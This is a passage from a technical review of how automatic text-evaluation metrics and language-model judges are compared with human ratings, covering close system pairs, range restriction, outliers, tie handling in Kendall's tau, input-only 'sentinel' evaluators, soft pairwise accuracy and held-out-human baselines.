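Machine translation provides many more pairs of systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* compared automatic scores with human ratings for 1,362 pairs from WMT 2019. When BLEU scores differed significantly by up to 3 points, human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the cases. Even when the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, the same was true in about a quarter of cases. A difference in human ratings can be real without being significant, but published improvements are often only 1 or 2 BLEU points.

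### How much of the fall comes from the selection

Any imperfect evaluator would do worse on the pairs with the smallest score gaps. The gap between two systems' scores reflects both a real difference in quality and the evaluator's error, so when the gap is tiny, a small error is enough to put the wrong system ahead.

A simple model gives an idea of how large this effect should be. Suppose the systems' average evaluator scores and average human ratings jointly follow a bell curve. Tau is then (2/π) arcsin r, where r is Pearson's correlation, so a tau of 0.45 corresponds to an r of 0.65. If the evaluator's gap between two systems is d times the standard deviation of all such gaps, the chance that people prefer the same system is

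P(agree) = Φ( r × d / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no gap, the chance is 50%, and it rises as the gap grows. For the closest fifth of pairs, d is below about 0.25 and the average chance is 54%, which gives a tau of 0.09. An evaluator with ROUGE-1's overall tau should thus get 13 of the 24 closest pairs right, and that is the number it got right.

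ROUGE-1's poor performance on close pairs in SummEval is therefore what one would expect from its errors on pairs in general, and is no evidence of a special weakness in judging similar systems. For BERTScore, the model predicts a tau of 0.26, or agreement with the human ratings on about 15 of 24 pairs. BERTScore agreed on 17, slightly more than expected.

The selection is still the right one for somebody reading a results table. A researcher who sees that a new system leads by 0.4 ROUGE points wants to know how often such a lead means that people would prefer the new system. The relevant evidence comes from pairs with similar leads, not from pairs 10 points apart. The overall tau of 0.45 is therefore misleading for this purpose, although it is calculated correctly.

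A better objection is that the close pairs in SummEval may not resemble the ones researchers care about. They are mostly unrelated systems that happened to get similar scores. A new system is often a modified version of an older one and shares much of its style. If ROUGE is biased towards that style, the bias will raise both scores and may largely cancel out. A lead of 0.4 points would then be more informative than it appears from the 24 pairs. But researchers often try many versions and publish the one with the highest score, so part of a typical lead is luck.

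### Good systems or similar systems

Other studies examined whether evaluators fail on good summaries in particular. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that researchers had tested most evaluators on the TAC summaries, which were poor by the standards of newer systems. There were no human ratings of better summaries for the same topics, so Peyrard measured whether five evaluators agreed with one another. A search program produced high-scoring summaries by recombining sentences from the source articles.

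On the original TAC summaries, the tau between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which also uses pairs of adjacent words, was 0.89. On the high-scoring summaries, it fell to 0.28. The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared sequence of words, fell from 0.53 to −0.19. Evaluators that disagree this much can't all be right, but human ratings are needed to tell which are wrong.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, dividing each topic's summaries into the low, middle and high thirds of the scoring range. On the TAC topics, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over the whole range, but 0.24 in the low third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 in the high third. The results for CNN and Daily Mail articles were similar. They concluded that the evaluators disagreed because the range was narrow, whether the summaries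 in it were good or bad.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose two sets of scores have a correlation of r. If one keeps only texts from a narrower band of the first set, so that its standard deviation shrinks to k times what it was, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation becomes

r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

If the correlation starts at 0.8 and the spread shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the correlation drops to 0.32. The evaluator's typical error is no larger than before, but there is less variation to measure.

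Peyrard had considered this explanation and rejected it, because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range and the TAC summaries only 35%. But Peyrard's selection method could also have lowered the correlations. Peyrard included a summary if at least one evaluator scored it above a standard baseline. This rule admits summaries that only one evaluator scored highly and excludes those that all the evaluators scored low, on which they would have agreed. The thirds used by Bhandari and colleagues have a similar problem, because they depend on the average of the evaluators' scores. If two summaries have the same average and one evaluator scores the first higher, another must score the second higher. Both studies therefore probably exaggerate how much evaluators disagree within a narrow range.

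Using REALSumm's human ratings, Bhandari and colleagues ranked the systems by human score and recalculated each evaluator's Pearson correlation with those scores for smaller and smaller groups at the top. For abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 kept a high correlation however small the group. For extractive systems, ROUGE's correlations rose as the group shrank. When the two types were mixed, the correlations of all the evaluators fell, and some became negative.

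The difference suggests that ROUGE treats the two types unequally, for example by giving one of them higher scores for the same content. If ROUGE were just less accurate on good summaries, agreement would probably fall within each type as well. But the smallest groups contain only a handful of systems, so the researchers ran no significance tests on them.

*Tangled up in BLEU* shows how unstable correlations are in such small groups of systems. The organisers of WMT 2019 had found that for some language pairs, the correlations approached zero or became negative when they kept only the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues instead moved a window of four systems along the whole ranking. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differed by only one system. The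 correlations showed no consistent trend from bad systems to good ones.

### One bad system

A few very bad systems can instead make an evaluator look much better than it is. In this invented example, the first four systems are close and the fifth is far behind.

| System | Evaluator's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.8 |
| B | 41 | 4.0 |
| C | 42 | 3.7 |
| D | 43 | 3.9 |
| E | 20 | 2.0 |

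Among systems A to D, Pearson's r and Kendall's tau are both exactly 0, so the evaluator's scores are no use for choosing between them. Adding E, which is last by a wide margin, raises r to 0.98 but tau only to 0.40, because tau depends on the order of the systems and not on the size of the gaps between them.

Real data contain cases nearly as extreme. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original sentence and needs no reference, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human scores of 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU had appeared almost as good as the best evaluators, but removing the same outliers lowered its correlation from 0.97 to 0.81, clearly behind them.

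Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores s alone, using medians because a single extreme value hardly affects them:

distance = |s − median(s)| / (1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|)

They drop a system if this distance exceeds 2.5. In the table, E's distance is about 12 and none of the others exceeds 1.4.

Dropping outliers doesn't always lower the correlation. For Gujarati to English, dropping them raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored the worst system too high. That was a serious error, and a correlation computed without that system would not show it, so it is better to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

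### How many ratings a close comparison needs

All these studies treat the human ratings as correct, which is least safe when systems are close. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated how many ratings people would need to provide. They imagined an ideal rater who gives every text its true score, so that the only uncertainty comes from which texts the rater happens to read. If these scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two systems' true averages differ by δ, then a standard formula for the number of texts per system is

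n ≈ 26 × σ² / δ²

This gives a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Because δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings needed.

In the 2019 WMT ratings, which use a scale of 0 to 100, σ was about 19. Detecting a difference of one point would take almost 10,000 ratings per system, even from the ideal rater. The top five Chinese-to-English systems that year were less than three points apart.

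Wei and Jia estimate σ at 0.655 on the five-point scale for SummEval's experts. By the formula, the smallest difference that 100 articles can reliably detect is then 0.33 points, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,100 articles. The 0.33 and 1,100 figures are somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that the two systems summarise different articles. SummEval's systems all summarised the same articles, so some of the variation between articles cancels out.

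Errors in the human judgments make every evaluator look worse than it is, but they can't account for ROUGE-1's low tau. If people had ranked a quarter of the 24 close pairs wrongly, and their errors were unrelated to ROUGE's, ROUGE-1's tau against the true order would still be only about 0.17, compared with the measured 0.08.

Wei and Jia's other analysis also suggests that most of ROUGE's errors come from the metric itself. They used the bootstrap to estimate how many errors came from noisy human ratings, how many from the limited number of articles, and how many would remain with unlimited data. On a version of SummEval with 17 systems, the best variant of ROUGE put 29.6% of system pairs in the wrong order, and they estimated that almost all of these errors would remain even with unlimited data.

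In machine translation, though, an automatic evaluator can be the better guide when ratings are few. Wei and Jia found that, over all pairs of systems from four years of WMT, BERTScore was as accurate as 600 crowdworker ratings per system. Its scores were slightly biased but hardly varied from one set of texts to another, whereas averages of a few hundred ratings varied a lot. On SummEval, none of the automatic evaluators matched the experts, no matter how few expert ratings were used.

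### Newer evaluators

Newer collections have so far provided little evidence about close pairs. In *OpinSummEval*, Shen and Wan (2023) had two people rate 14 systems' summaries of Yelp reviews on four qualities. ROUGE-1's system-level tau with these ratings was between −0.29 and −0.02, so it failed to match the human ranking of the systems even with the easy pairs included. Neural evaluators generally did better, but even those using GPT-3.5 did not correlate well with the ratings on every quality.

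In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) replaced Pyramid's statements with smaller question-and-answer pairs. They report that their automated version correlates better with the human scores than other widely used evaluators. But they rated only 10 systems, which form 45 pairs of systems. The closest fifth would be nine pairs, and an evaluator would have to rank at least eight of them correctly to show that it does better than chance.

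The 2024 GEM contest results are somewhat encouraging for language-model judges. The judges gave five of the six systems almost the same average score for grammaticality, yet still agreed with people about which system was better in at least eight of the ten pairs among those five. But people's averages for these systems were much further apart, so the systems were close only on the judges' scale.

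Deutsch and colleagues recommend that future collections of human ratings have people compare similar systems side by side, instead of rating varied systems one at a time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an evaluator that gets 60% of close pairs right from one that guesses, researchers would need about 190 unrelated pairs, each with enough human ratings to establish which system is better.

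## Twelve correlation measures applied to the same ratings

Four ways of grouping the scores and three coefficients give twelve ways to correlate an evaluator with human ratings. Gao and colleagues calculated all twelve on the same data to see how far the choice changes the ranking of evaluators, and which works best. They favoured global Pearson, which pools all the texts. In machine translation, however, an evaluator that never sees the translation can do well on that measure, which is a reason for caution.

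### Thirty sets of ratings and 32 evaluators

The data came from six collections of rated texts: SummEval, WebNLG 2020, translations from the 2023 WMT contest, two collections of stories and one of chatbot replies. Gao and colleagues treated each rated quality as a separate set of ratings and split two of the collections further, which gave 30 sets. Fourteen of the 32 evaluators were older programs such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The other 18 were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, each prompted to rate texts on scales of 1–5, 1–10 and 0–100, with the score on each scale taken either from one answer or from the average of ten.

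The researchers ranked the evaluators under each of the twelve measures. On SummEval, no two measures gave the same ranking. Changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient, and the other collections showed a similar pattern.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, but older evaluators that use reference translations beat them on single segments of text.

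### Two tests of a measure

Nobody knows the true ranking of the evaluators, so Gao and colleagues could not check which measure ranks them correctly. They tested the measures for two other properties.

The first is the power to tell evaluators apart. It is assessed by running a permutation test on each of the 496 pairs of evaluators, to test the gap between their correlations with human ratings, and averaging the p-values. A lower average means the measure finds clearer differences.

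The second property is stability. They split the inputs into random halves, ranked the evaluators on each half, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. A higher average means greater stability. Each cell below gives the average p-value, then the stability, over all 30 sets.

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
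| System-level | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |
| Input-level | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| Item-level | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |
| Global | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |

Global Pearson is best on both tests. Its stability of 0.774 means that about 89% of evaluator pairs are in the same order in both halves. System-level Kendall has a stability of 0.486, which corresponds to about 74% of pairs.

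Part of that gap comes from the choice of collections, since 20 of the 30 sets have only five or six systems. Five systems form ten pairs, so Kendall's tau can take only 11 values if there are no ties, and many of the 32 evaluators must get the same value as another. On the four SummEval sets, which have 16 systems, system-level Kendall does much better, with an average p-value of 0.18 and a stability of 0.69, but is still well behind global Pearson's 0.06 and 0.85.

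Global Pearson's advantage over input-level Pearson is small and depends on the data. On SummEval, the two have the same average p-value to two decimals, and input-level Pearson is more stable, at 0.88. On all five WebNLG sets, global Pearson distinguishes between evaluators better.

A measure can also do well on both tests without ranking evaluators by quality. For example, a measure that ranked them by how strongly they favour short texts would give almost the same ranking on both halves of the data and find many significant differences. Global Pearson does use human ratings, but part of what it rewards is also unrelated to quality.

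### Evaluators that never see the translation

Suppose two systems each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. People rate the translations of the easy sentence 5 and 4, and those of the hard sentence 2 and 1. An evaluator that uses only the original sentence gives both easy translations 90 and both hard ones 50. Its global Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 0.95. Its item-level correlation is 1, because each system's translation of the easy sentence has both the higher rating and the higher score. But the evaluator gives equal scores to translations of the same sentence, so it can't identify the better one. Its input-level correlation is therefore undefined, which researchers can count as 0.

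An evaluator that reads only the input can do no better than give every text the average human rating for its input. Its global Pearson correlation is then √η², where η² is the share of the variance in the ratings that lies between inputs. In the example, η² is 0.9, which gives the correlation of 0.95. For the crowd's ratings in SummEval, η² by article was between 0.11 and 0.16, so an evaluator that read only the articles could reach a correlation of at most 0.33 to 0.40.

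Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built real evaluators of this kind, which they call sentinels. They trained three copies of a neural network to predict human scores from earlier WMT contests. They gave one copy only the original sentence, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation to be scored. The third can detect whether a translation reads well but not whether it is correct. They then added the sentinels to the results of the 2023 contest. These are the Pearson rankings for Chinese to English, where evaluators share a rank if they don't differ significantly.

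| Evaluator | Global | Item-level | Input-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, translation only | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Sentinel, original only | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 5 | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |

GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to judge translations, and COMET is a neural evaluator trained on human scores. With the texts pooled, both rank below a program that has no access to the translation, but GEMBA-MQM shares first place when translations of the same sentence are compared with each other.

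Perrella and colleagues think the sentinels learned which sentences are hard to translate, for instance because they are long or contain many names. They suspect that the best trained evaluators do the same. The four that beat the sentinels on the global measure correlated more strongly with the sentinel that sees only the original (0.69 to 0.75) than with the human scores (0.63 to 0.65). This fits their suspicion, but the sentinels resemble those evaluators in design and training data, which would produce some correlation anyway. The researchers also found that one of the four, XCOMET-Ensemble, almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation of more than 400 characters, although people had rated many of these as perfect or nearly perfect.

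The same problem appeared in the next year's data. On English-to-German translations from WMT 2024, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a global Pearson correlation of 0.262 for the sentinel that is given only the original text. It ranked 13th of 26, ahead of BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149).

Pooling still has some value. Perrella and colleagues accept that it is the only grouping that tests whether an evaluator recognises good and bad translations in absolute terms. A publisher with time to check a tenth of its translations would be right to start with the difficult originals, but a sentinel could help to find those without reading the translations. A global correlation is therefore more informative when reported with the figure for a sentinel trained on the same kind of data, or with the input-level correlation. Gao and colleagues mention the sentinel study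 but included no sentinels among their 32 evaluators.

### Pooling the differences

Input-level Pearson has its own weakness, as the nine-text example at the start showed. It rescales the scores for each input, so a spread of 4 points counts as much as a spread of 40. If nine of ten translations are perfect and the tenth has a misplaced comma, the tenth's score becomes an extreme outlier.

As a compromise, Dilanni and Deutsch propose comparing only texts for the same input. For each pair of texts, they calculate the difference in the evaluator's scores and the difference in the human ratings. They then calculate a single Pearson correlation over the pairs from all inputs. Identifying which inputs are hard doesn't improve an evaluator's result, and large differences count for more than small ones.

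In the nine-text example this correlation is 0.46, compared with −0.33 for input-level Pearson and 0.38 for global Pearson. It is positive because the evaluator was right on the one input where its scores were far apart. The drawback is that one input with extreme scores can determine the result. In Dilanni and Deutsch's tests with artificial errors, a single extreme score hurt their measure more than it hurt input-level Pearson.

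On the WMT 2024 data, their measure ranked the two sentinels that aren't given the translation last and the one given only the translation 16th. Other measures ranked the translation-only sentinel between 6th and 11th.

### Four values of tau for one judge

Kendall's tau avoids the problem of extreme scores because it uses only the order of the texts. On single texts, though, it runs into ties. As before, P and Q count the pairs in the same and in opposite order, and T and U the pairs that tie only in the evaluator's scores or only in the human ratings. The usual version is

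tau-b = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + T)(P + Q + U) ]

The first bracket counts the pairs that people put in some order, and the second counts the pairs that the evaluator did.

Suppose people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2. Of the six pairs, the judge orders four correctly (P = 4) and none wrongly (Q = 0), and ties two (T = 2). The human ratings have no ties (U = 0). Tau-b is therefore 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.82. Other versions of tau give quite different results, and *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the years in which WMT used each one.

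| Treatment of the judge's ties | Formula | Result | WMT contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as a wrong order | (P − Q − T) / (P + Q + T) | 0.33 | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| They earn nothing but stay in the total | (P − Q) / (P + Q + T) | 0.67 | 2014–2016 |
| Tau-b | as above | 0.82 | 2021–2022 |
| They drop out | (P − Q) / (P + Q) | 1.00 | 2013 |

The judge made no outright mistakes, so a correlation of 1.00 is defensible. But it failed to separate a third of the pairs, and someone choosing between two texts would prefer a measure that accounts for this.

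Ties used to be rare in machine translation, but language-model judges produce many. On English-to-German translations from WMT 2022, a judge based on GPT-4 gave equal scores to 70% of the pairs of translations of the same segment, compared with 0.7% for Metric-X, a neural evaluator with continuous scores. Out of 18 evaluators, the GPT-4 judge ranked first under tau-b but 15th under the version that treats ties as errors. MaTESe, which also produces many ties, fell from second to 16th. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random could have raised its correlation under the second version from −0.46 to about 0.15.

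Tau-b can be too generous to evaluators that often give tied scores. If an evaluator gives every translation of a segment the same score, tau-b is undefined, and in practice researchers leave that segment out of the average. MaTESe's average was 0.281 over 773 segments, and Metric-X's was 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 segments, however, Metric-X reached 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues also showed that one could exploit this rule. When they rounded Metric-X's scores to a few whole numbers, its tau-b rose sharply because many of the difficult segments dropped out.

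### G-Eval's weighted scores

G-Eval avoids most ties by using a probability-weighted average as its score:

score = Σ s × p(s)

Here p(s) is the model's probability of giving the rating s. If the model gives one summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the summary scores 4.4. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 4.1. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval had it rate each summary 20 times and used the share of each rating as p(s).

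On SummEval, the input-level Spearman correlation between G-Eval with GPT-4 and the expert ratings, averaged over the four qualities, was 0.514 with the weighting and 0.502 without it. Kendall's tau reversed the order, at 0.418 with the weighting and 0.446 without it. The model is now several generations old, but the figures show that the same design choice appeared to help under one coefficient and hurt under another.

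The developers attribute the lower tau to ties. To see how this can happen, suppose people tie no pairs, while a judge ties 45% of them and orders 80% of the rest correctly. As shares of all pairs, P is 0.44, Q is 0.11 and T is 0.45, so tau-b is 0.33/√0.55 = 0.44. If weighted scores then break all the ties and put 60% of those pairs in the right order, the judge becomes more informative, because 60% is better than guessing. But tau-b falls to 0.33 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.42. It would rise only if the judge ordered more than about 63% of the formerly tied pairs correctly, which is a demanding standard because those pairs are usually the hardest.

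The 45% figure is realistic, since Gao and colleagues report it for GPT-4 Turbo with one answer per text on a 1–5 scale. Averaging ten answers lowered it to 18%, and averaging ten answers on a 0–100 scale lowered it to 2%.

Gao and colleagues also tested how the twelve measures change as the number of answers averaged into the judge's score rises from one to ten. Most of the correlations with human ratings rose, but those that used Kendall's tau or system-level averages hardly changed. They had expected a rise, at least until the judge's scores were as finely graded as the human ones, and they treat the lack of one as a weakness of these measures. This seems too harsh for the system-level measures, because a system's average over 100 texts is finely graded even if every single score is a whole number, so extra gradations add little. Tau-b probably hardly changed because, as in the calculation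 above, the gain from ordering more pairs and the loss of leniency towards ties roughly cancel.

### Credit for correct ties

A tie can be correct, because two texts can be equally good. Deutsch and colleagues found that people's scores tied on 53% of the pairs in the 2022 English-to-German data, mostly because neither translation had any errors. No standard version of tau rewards an evaluator for tying a pair that people also tied. In one of their examples, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about the six pairs that people tied. Their tau-b values are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77.

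The researchers propose pairwise accuracy instead, the share of pairs that the evaluator either orders as people do or correctly ties. If B is the number of pairs that tie on both sides,

accuracy = (P + B) / (P + Q + T + U + B)

This gives 0.93 and 0.60 in the example. It would be unfair to evaluators such as Metric-X, which almost never give two texts exactly the same score. Tie calibration, the second part of the proposal, therefore treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. A program tries the possible values of ε for each evaluator and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

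Suppose people rate four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and an evaluator scores them 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60. Without calibration, the evaluator agrees with the human ratings on the three pairs that include the last summary but not on the other three, which people rated equally, so its accuracy is 0.5. With ε set to 0.02, the evaluator's scores for the first three summaries count as ties, and its accuracy is 1.

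Calibration on the test data has a drawback, which Perrella and colleagues showed with another kind of sentinel. They added random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, enough to break ties but too little to change the order of any two different scores. The noise contains no information, so the noisy version should do no better than the original. Yet it did much better when they removed many of the human ties from the data. With no human ties left, it would have come second and the original second to last.

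When people ordered a pair, a tie is always an error, but breaking the tie at random is right half the time. In the calculation for G-Eval, random tie-breaking would raise accuracy from 0.44 to about 0.67. The threshold ε can undo this noise where human ties are common, but it can't remove ties that are already in an evaluator's scores. Choosing ε on separate data didn't solve the problem, because the results then depended on whether those data had a similar share of ties.

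The measure also gives good and useless evaluators similar scores when ties are common. On the 2022 data, an evaluator that gave every translation the same score would have an accuracy of 0.534, compared with 0.605 for the best evaluator.

Gao and colleagues report that the SummEval experts' average ratings tie on 67% of summary pairs for consistency and 53% for fluency, but on only 10% for coherence and 13% for relevance. Rewarding ties would therefore change the results for consistency a great deal and those for coherence hardly at all. Gao and colleagues also doubt that ties on a five-point scale deserve as much trust as ties in translation, where experts mark individual errors. Raters may think two summaries differ by almost a full point and still give both a 4.

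Dilanni and Deutsch give a further reason for doubt. They treated two later rounds of human scores for the 2023 English-to-German translations as if they came from evaluators. Accuracy with tie calibration ranked these rounds fifth and eighth, behind several programs, while the pooled-difference measure ranked them first and second. Dilanni and Deutsch assume that human scores should rank highest. That isn't certain, because a single round contains chance errors that a program can avoid, but such errors would probably matter most for small differences between good translations.

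### Comparing degrees of confidence

Ties are rare when whole systems are compared, and pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the evaluator and human raters put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (tau + 1)/2. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), it came into use in 2021 to replace Pearson's coefficient, which a few outlying systems can distort.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with pairwise accuracy. Fourteen systems form only 91 pairs, so accuracy can take few values. In the 2022 English-to-German contest, 21 evaluators had 11 different accuracies among them, and five had the same one. Accuracy also treats a near-tie as a firm decision, so a trivial change in an evaluator's average scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

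Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how confidently people and the evaluator prefer one system to the other. For each pair of systems A and B, a permutation test swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen segments many times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which A's lead is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better, 0.5 that there is nothing between them, and a value near 1 that B is clearly better. With pₕ from the human ratings and pₑ from the evaluator's scores,

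soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |pₕ − pₑ|

Suppose people clearly prefer A, with a p-value of 0.01. If the evaluator's p-value moves from 0.49 to 0.51, plain accuracy for this pair drops from 1 to 0, but the soft version drops only from 0.52 to 0.50.

On the 2022 English-to-German data, soft accuracy gave each of the 21 evaluators a different value, and the number of evaluator pairs that differed significantly rose from 108 to 163 out of 210. The average rise across six sets of translations was 31%. The rankings also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems. This evidence is similar to that from Gao and colleagues' two tests and has the same limit, because a clear and stable ranking can still be wrong.

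Soft accuracy may also be biased when human ratings are scarce. Suppose system A really is better than system B, but people have rated so few texts that the p-value from their ratings is 0.20. An evaluator that detects the difference reliably, with a p-value of 0.01, scores 0.81 on this pair, while a noisier one with a p-value of 0.20 scores 1. With more ratings, the human p-values for systems that really differ move towards 0 or 1, and this bias shrinks.

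### What the contests use now

WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official measure for whole systems in 2024 and used it again in 2025, along with input-level accuracy with tie calibration for single segments. *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, from September 2026, also uses soft accuracy as its main measure.

The latest contest, with entries due in August 2026, had several parts. In the part for quality scores, WMT (2026) ranks evaluators by their correlation with human scores, for both segments and whole systems, though its overview doesn't specify a coefficient. The human scores run from 0 to 100, which should produce fewer ties than a five-point scale. Other parts do not correlate quality scores. In one, programs mark the errors in a translation, and their results combine the share of markings that are right with the share of errors found, with more weight on serious errors. In another, programs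 judge only whether a translation is free of errors.

Translation research still uses tau-b. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a contest for evaluators of translated speech, uses it to measure agreement with human ratings among translations of the same input, and uses soft accuracy for whole systems.

Summarisation seems to have kept the older coefficients. Narayanan's 2026 analysis of SummEval used global Pearson. *DIFFSCORE* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluator that scores a text by how well a language model can restore words hidden from it. The paper copies the experimental set-up of an older evaluator, BARTScore, so that the two can be compared directly. It reports Spearman's coefficient on single texts for SummEval, Pearson's across systems for REALSumm, and pairwise accuracy for a third collection, then averages these with the results from other collections.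 The new evaluator averages 0.544, against 0.519 for BARTScore. This lead of 0.025 is hard to interpret because the average mixes accuracy, where guessing would score about 0.5, with correlations, where it would score 0.

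## Language-model judges of code summaries where raters disagree

Researchers often defend a language-model judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Zeng and colleagues did this for GPT-4 as a judge of commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to their code. Six volunteers rated each message, and GPT-4's correlation with the average of their ratings was close to the correlations between pairs of volunteers. Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person.

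He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this comparison favours GPT-4. It had to match an average of six ratings, in which much of the chance error cancels out, while each volunteer had to match the noisier ratings of one other person.

### How averaging helps the judge

Suppose people's ratings vary with a quality that everyone perceives (variance S) and with chance errors of their own (variance E). The judge perceives the same quality, with errors of variance V. Its correlation with the average rating of k people is then

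S / √[ (S + V)(S + E/k) ]

Suppose half the variance in each person's ratings is shared with other raters and half is individual error. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge whose errors had 2.4 times the variance of a person's would also reach 0.50 against the average of six people, so it would look as good as a person. But its correlation with any one person would be only 0.38.

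For a fair comparison, we can leave out each rater in turn and measure how well their ratings match the average of the others. This held-out-human baseline is 0.65 in the example, well above the judge's 0.50. It is still a modest standard, because an error-free judge would reach 0.93.

On SummEval, Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts, compared with 0.76 between one expert and the other two. The experts had seen one another's scores, which may have raised the correlation between them.

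### Splitting texts by how far raters agreed

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual comparison overstates judges' quality most on texts that people disagree about. Their largest datasets were SNLI and MNLI, each with about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people had decided whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet answered the same question 20 times per pair, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority. They also tested several judges against SummEval's expert ratings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one part of MNLI and for Mistral Large's coherence scores on SummEval.

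| Texts | Share of texts | People with one another | Judge with people's majority or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MNLI, all five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MNLI, four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| MNLI, three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| SummEval, all | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| SummEval, all three experts agree | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| SummEval, all three differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

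Over all the MNLI pairs, the judge seems to match people. It seems to beat them on the disputed pairs and falls behind where they agree. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that the judge only appears to match people overall because the human labels are uncertain. They showed that even random labels can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. For example, if two people always give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they never agree with each other, but a coin toss always agrees with one of them.

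However, the human figures depend on how the texts were sorted. People agree perfectly on unanimous texts by definition, so a judge can at best match them there. The judge's own figures are more informative. On MNLI, its agreement with the majority drops from 0.83 to 0.37 as the pairs become more disputed. On SummEval, alpha is lower for the unanimous summaries, but Spearman's coefficient is slightly higher (0.62, against 0.57 where all three experts differ). The two measures probably differ because of how Mistral used the scale. It hardly ever gave a 5, although that was the experts' median for over 24% of the summaries, and people agree most often at the ends of the scale.

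Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement, using more than one coefficient, and charting the ratings. They also suggest a measure that doesn't reduce the human ratings to a single number, for use where opinions legitimately differ. In their example, three people rate one text 2, 2 and 3, another 1, 2 and 2, and a third 2, 3 and 3. Judge A scores the texts 3, 1 and 2, each time matching a rating that somebody gave that text. Judge B scores them 1, 3 and 4, and never matches one. Yet Kendall's tau with the median ratings is 0 for A and 0.82 for B.

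Elangovan and colleagues' measure groups texts by median human rating and, within each group, compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of all the human ratings. The distance is 0.56 for A and 0.65 for B, so A now ranks ahead of B. But the whole difference comes from the third text. The other two texts have the same median, so the measure pools them, and each judge gave one a 1 and the other a 3. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss errors on single texts.

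### Nine comparisons with a held-out human

He and colleagues applied the held-out-human baseline to three software engineering collections. For each, they used the judge that the original study reported as its best.

- **Code summaries:** 1,163 short descriptions of what a piece of Java or Python code does. Three people from a group of nine rated each summary from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
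- **Commit messages:** 400 messages by human programmers, from the study by Zeng and colleagues. Six volunteers rated each from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- **Code readability:** 124 snippets of Java. Nine computer science students rated each on a five-point scale. The judge was Mistral Large.

The researchers compared each judge with the median human rating, and each held-out human rater with the median rating of the others. All the figures are alpha values.

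| Ratings | People with one another | Judge with the median | Held-out human with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
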